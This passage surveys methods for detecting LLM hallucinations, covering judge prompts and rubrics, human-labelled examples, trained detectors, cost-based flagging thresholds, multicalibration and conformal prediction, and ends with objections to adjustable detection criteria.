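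The classifier reads only the request, so it can miss factual claims in unexpected parts of the response, such as a historical note at the end of a story. The paper also lists code generation among the tasks that mostly don't need factual checks, but models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist, which is a reason to check code too. Once a response is selected for checking, the detector also needs something to check it against. HaluGate uses material from the user and results from tools such as databases, so it would have little to compare the response with if a factual question came with neither.

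*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) links each type of task to the errors that can occur in it. It distinguishes tasks that expand the input (such as story writing), restate it, condense it or continue from it. Unsupported additions count as errors only where the output has to stick to the input, and invented people don't count as errors in fiction. *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (2025) takes a similar approach to questions, giving a small detector the question type, a verification strategy and a plan before it judges the response.

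Some evidence suggests that different tasks need different detectors. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), methods based on uncertainty or a model's internals did better on maths problems than one that altered keywords, while checks against evidence became highly competitive when reference information was available. But the paper's categories describe errors after the fact, and it warns that they aren't meant for assigning examples to detectors.

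A detector that checks answers against medical guidelines can still use the wrong guideline. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags on answers about European heart guidelines, of which only 284 were true hallucinations. Differences between sources caused 50 flags and differences between versions caused 37, so a better choice of reference might have prevented up to 14% of the flags. It would not have prevented the largest group of false alarms, which were 235 verifier errors.

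### Giving the judge its rules

An LLM judge's prompt can include the reference, the conflict policy and the limits on outside knowledge. In the quiz experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 matched the human labels much more closely when it was prompted to flag false claims instead of unsupported ones.

The same change made a weaker judge, Llama-3-8B, worse. Its agreement fell on two of the three sets of answers, and with the new rule it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers by Mistral-7B. It had applied the rule correctly to a few simple test cases, so passing such a test doesn't show that a judge can apply a rule to realistic answers. Valjakka and colleagues recommend validating each judge on a small set of human labels that follow the intended criterion.

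A developer can also write a separate rule for each kind of error. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu and colleagues use one prompt for contradictions of known facts and another for fabrications. In the contradiction prompt, they tell the judge to ignore claims that are merely unsupported. The fabrication prompt covers claims that no reliable source can substantiate, as well as disputed opinions presented as established facts. With separate verdicts, an operator could block contradictions and add a warning to fabrications. Dubanowska and colleagues likewise advise researchers to look for specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination.

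Some judges use a separate rubric for each task. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents in China, has seven judge prompts, each for one group of errors. Each task's rubric lists the sources an answer must cite and marks which error types apply, and the judge may not add criteria. This keeps the verdicts consistent, but the judge could miss an error that the rubric's author didn't foresee.

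The rubric-based judge in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of code, agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses (kappa 0.91). That figure may be slightly high because the researchers re-examined their own labels wherever the judge disagreed. Most disagreements involved code that called a nonexistent function from a real package. Agreement was only 67% on the finer question of how the model had behaved when it hallucinated.

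Rules often need correction once people see how a judge applies them. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models must read a name or a time that isn't legible in the image. At first, the judge marked some models as hallucinating when they correctly read other words in the picture, such as "POLICE". The researchers therefore listed the permitted words for each image. This removes one source of false alarms, but nobody can write such a list in advance for photos that users upload.

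Giving a detector more guidance doesn't always improve its overall results. In the *JuICE* experiment on cultural errors, definitions and examples helped a judge find more errors but also led it to raise more false alarms.

### Learning from human-labelled errors

When a written rule is unclear, examples can show a judge how people applied it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, which uses examples in this way to judge summaries. The examples come from FaithBench, which has ten human-annotated summaries of each of its 75 articles. To judge one summary, FaithJudge gives an LLM the other nine summaries of the same article, together with the spans that annotators marked, the related passages in the article and the labels "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable".

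The table shows balanced accuracy on FaithBench. The middle column gives each judge's best result with any of three ordinary prompts.

| Judge | Without examples | With labelled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The larger judges improved by 11 to 15 points, while the smallest didn't improve. Tamber and colleagues calculated these scores only on clear cases, leaving out summaries labelled benign or questionable. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries, which leaves open how to treat true additions.

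The example summaries have to be of the same article because their labels show which of its details models tend to get wrong. If annotators have marked a wrong date in one summary, the judge can check for the same error in the next. The labels also show how the annotators read an ambiguous sentence in the article. Labelled summaries of a different article could illustrate the general rule, but they wouldn't contain this information.

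Most of the annotation work therefore comes at the start. FaithBench needed annotations for 750 summaries, but the same labels can help judge any number of new models on the same 75 articles. This suits a leaderboard but not a chatbot whose users upload their own documents, because someone would have to annotate several summaries of each document before the judge could check the one the user wanted. Mistakes in the labels can also carry over into the judge's decisions, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some in FaithBench.

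The gain seems worthwhile for a leaderboard. FaithJudge ordered six pairs of the ten models differently from the human ranking, while Vectara's older detector ordered 16 pairs differently. (Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, which runs both leaderboards.) FaithJudge, again given labelled responses to the same source, also agreed with human labels better than an ordinary prompt did on all three RAGTruth tasks.

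An alternative is to train one detector on many tasks, so that it needs no new labels for each document. Xu and colleagues did this with about 90,000 examples from stories, summaries, dialogue, maths and other tasks, using GPT-4o to insert the errors. The table compares the yes-or-no version of their 14-billion-parameter detector with GPT-4o on other benchmarks. Scores are accuracy, except for FaithBench, which uses balanced accuracy.

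| Benchmark | GPT-4o | HAD |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 86.3% | 92.4% |
| HaluEval summaries | 71.4% | 84.6% |
| HaluEval dialogue | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| HaluEval general requests | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| FaithBench | 56.3% | 57.7% |

HAD did better on the three parts of HaluEval with synthetic errors but worse on general requests, where the responses came from a real model. It also gained almost nothing on FaithBench, which has natural errors too. This suggests that HAD partly learned what inserted errors look like, as other detectors trained on synthetic data seem to have done. Its limited knowledge was another weakness. When Xu and colleagues added a retrieved Wikipedia passage, its F1 rose from 27 to 52 for errors of factual inference but only from 36 to 38 for wrongly recalled facts.

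Training across languages has had similar benefits and limits, as the multilingual detector trained on translated FAVA data showed.

### Graded labels and human review

Graded labels, such as VeriGray's, distinguish true but unsupported additions from invented ones. *JointCQ* (2025) labels each claim as correct, hallucinated or unverifiable. An operator could then reject unverifiable claims in medical records but only flag them in a travel guide.

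LLM judges are still poor at assigning the middle labels. When Tamber and colleagues gave FaithJudge three labels to choose from, it correctly labeled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries and labeled 51 of them consistent. The researchers now use it only for yes-or-no verdicts. A system that sends gray cases to people therefore needs another way to find those cases.

One option is to look for disagreement between judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five judges assess 400 responses from two small models acting as a dental hygiene coach. At least one other judge confirmed 96% of the hallucination flags from Gemma 4 31B, but only 68% of those from GPT-6.1 Sol. The 39 GPT-6.1 Sol flags that no other judge confirmed would be good candidates for human review. They could be false alarms or errors that the other four judges missed, and the study had no human labels to distinguish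 the two.

Agreement helps reviewers decide which items to check first, but even items flagged in every arm of an experiment still need review. In the audit of heart guidelines, 56% of the items flagged in all four arms were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

Reviewers also disagree. In the study of news summaries by Atasoy and colleagues, the two reviewers agreed on 88% of 41 disputed cases from one dataset and 83% of 100 from another. They also tended to choose "hallucination" whenever they saw any sign of inconsistency. Reviewers therefore need the same written criterion as the judge. Otherwise, they would decide the disputed cases by a different rule from the rest.

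### Setting the threshold

Suppose that a detector gives an answer a probability p of being hallucinated. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the answer is a mistake only if the answer is sound, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of passing it is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when:

> p × M > (1 − p) × F

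Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (M + F) > F, so the rule is:

> flag if p > F ÷ (F + M)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which computer security alerts to escalate. The formula also resembles the one for the confidence targets that tell a model when to answer.

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might for a drug dose, the detector should flag any answer whose probability of being hallucinated is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05. If a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss, as it might in a brainstorming tool where warnings interrupt the user, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The detector would flag an answer with a 0.3 probability of being hallucinated in the first setting but not in the second.

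The rule changes if the system can also send an answer to a human reviewer. Let p be the probability that the answer contains a hallucination, M the loss from missing a hallucination, F the loss from wrongly blocking an answer, and R the cost of a review, all in the same units. If reviewers are always right, review is better than passing the answer when p > R ÷ M, and better than blocking it when p < 1 − R ÷ F. With R = 1, F = 5 and M = 20, the system should pass answers with p below 0.05, block those with p above 0.8 and send the rest to a reviewer. In practice reviewers make mistakes, so review is less attractive than this calculation suggests.

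Operators often can't put numbers on these costs. *HALMES* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations in models that handle images, instead sets a limit on the share of normal segments that the detector may wrongly flag. It then picks the threshold that catches the most hallucinations within that limit. This is easier to apply, but the choice of limit still implies a judgment about how much false alarms matter.

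Many detector scores aren't probabilities, so an operator can't compare them directly with a threshold of 0.05. *RODS* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.09 caught nearly 80% of hallucinated images of faces and wrongly flagged under 20% of normal ones. The 0.09 is a point on the detector's own scale, not a 9% chance of hallucination. The paper suggests a lower threshold for medical images, but an operator would have to find it by testing on medical images.

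*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives the same warning about its own detector, whose score ranks answers but isn't a calibrated probability. The detector's 85% precision at one threshold also depends heavily on the base rate, since three quarters of the answers in that test were wrong.

### Probabilities that hold in each group

A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the answers it gives a 20% chance of being hallucinated are hallucinated. The cost rule requires this to be true within each group of answers the operator cares about, because errors in different groups can cancel out in the average.

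Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such a case among a model's answers to computer security questions. Their predictor gave one set of answers an average error probability of 24%, and 25% were wrong, so it seemed well calibrated. But 50% were wrong where the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 9% of the rest. If a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm, the system would flag answers with an error probability above about 33%. It would therefore pass this whole set, including the group in which half were wrong. The published figures imply that the two groups had only 34 and 53 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

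Multicalibration can correct such errors by requiring the probabilities to be approximately right within each of several groups, which may overlap. The usual procedure finds the group and score level where the predictions are furthest from the observed rate, giving more weight to larger groups. It replaces those predictions with the observed rate and repeats until the remaining errors are small.

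Fedorova and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen3-8B, using its answers to four sets of questions. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On MMLU, the score fell from 0.233 to 0.137 when they calibrated all the answers together. It fell to 0.127 when they grouped the answers by topic, and to 0.112 when they also grouped them by the model's reasoning. Across the four sets, adding the reasoning groups reduced the score by 4.5% to 15% compared with topics alone. Ordinary calibration therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but it would have left errors like the one in the computer security answers.

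The method needs labelled answers from the setting where the detector will run. A service with five tasks in ten languages has 50 groups, so even 100 labels per group would total 5,000. An LLM judge could supply the labels, but the probabilities would then predict the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues found that each predictor did best on the benchmark that supplied its labels, although predictors that used the reasoning groups transferred well.

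Calibration doesn't help if a detector can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that handle images, hallucination rates ranged from about 6% to 47% depending on the application. In the application with the highest rate, one probe had an AUROC of about 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Calibrated probabilities there would all be close to 47%, so the cost rule would flag either nearly every answer or almost none.

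### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) summarizes how Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to factuality in 2024. Their method splits an answer into claims, scores each claim by comparing the answer with alternative answers, and removes claims that score below a threshold.

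Choosing the threshold requires n labelled answers. For each one, the method finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) defines this formally, counting a claim as true if the ground truth implies it. The n thresholds are then sorted from lowest to highest. For an acceptable error rate α, the threshold for new answers is the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 labelled answers and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th value. At least 90% of new answers should then contain no false claims after filtering, as long as they come from the same source as the labelled ones.

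An answer with no claims left also counts as free of errors, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is useful. The guarantee also depends on the criterion for correctness. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if its support from a reference reaches a level set for the task. Lowering that level would make the same 90% guarantee easier to meet but less meaningful. Filtering claims one by one can also remove a step in an argument and keep the conclusion that depends on it. Some methods preserve the steps, but they require information about which claims depend on which.

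The 90% is an average, so a single threshold can do much worse on hard questions and better on easy ones. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) let the threshold vary with signs of difficulty. Their guarantee is different, because the system keeps several sampled answers and aims to include at least one that is correct. The table shows how often it succeeded in its worst-performing group, with a range for two versions of the method.

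| Test | Target | Single threshold | Varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 70% | 49.3% | 62.8% to 69.2% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% to 88.8% |
| Flickr8k (image captions) | 97% | 85.2% | 93.2% to 95.2% |

The varying threshold helped in every test but still fell short of the target in the worst group. A simpler method that learned a varying threshold without the conformal correction did nearly as well, scoring 68.7% on TriviaQA, so most of the gain seems to come from adapting to difficulty. The choice of difficulty measure also mattered, as a version of the method that used a different measure scored only 45.1% on TriviaQA, lower than the single threshold.

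No method can guarantee the target for every individual input without further assumptions, so someone has to choose which groups of inputs the guarantee should cover. Ye and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty, and Fedorova and colleagues grouped them by topic and reasoning. Neither study tested groups based on language or culture, although detectors' error rates also differ between those groups.

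### Objections to adjustable criteria

A detector that adjusts to its setting can misidentify that setting. Suppose a classifier decides which outputs to check and wrongly skips a tenth of the hallucinations. A detector that catches 80% of the hallucinations it checks would then catch only 72% overall. If the classifier instead mistook a story for factual writing, the detector would flag every invented character. A user could also ask for a "fictional" legal brief, receive invented cases without a warning and file the brief in court.

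The system doesn't always have to guess which rule applies. The operator of a tool for summarizing patient records knows the task and can choose in advance what the summaries are checked against. A general chatbot can use the response as well as the request to decide what needs checking, so that a factual note after a story still gets checked. If the right rule is still unclear, it is usually safer to check the answer and show the user the assumptions behind the check. These precautions mean that fewer checks can be skipped, but a fixed criterion would also be wrong for many of the same outputs.

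Operators may also choose lenient rules out of self-interest. When they apply the cost rule, they can choose whose losses to count. A company that loses customers when it shows warnings, but doesn't pay for the harm from a wrong dose, could calculate a threshold of 0.8 where a patient would want 0.05. It could also choose a judge model that flags fewer responses. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39% of one model's responses, while the reported figures imply that a Granite model flagged at most 7% of the same responses.

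Fixing the criterion in advance limits this freedom. The operator would record the reference, the conflict policy, the permitted outside knowledge, the judge and the threshold before seeing the results. The operator could still correct the rule later, as with the list of permitted words for each image, but should test the revised rule on new outputs. The operator could also choose a lenient rule in advance, so customers or regulators may need to set a minimum standard for uses such as medicine.

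The remaining objection is that scores would no longer be comparable. If one company counts true additions as hallucinations and another doesn't, equally reliable models can have very different hallucination rates, as GPT-5's results on VeriGray showed.

Reporting results under several criteria would show such differences. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue more broadly for profiles instead of single scores, since one model may be more accurate than another but less well calibrated. A hallucination profile could give the rates of contradictions and unsupported claims, along with the result under the operator's own rule. Companies could compare the two rates if they all used the same test outputs and judge, while the result under the operator's rule would show how the system performs in its own setting.

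A company could still advertise only the lowest of the three rates. Whoever runs the benchmark therefore has to name its main criterion before the test and publish the labels for each claim, so that others can recalculate the rate under a different rule.
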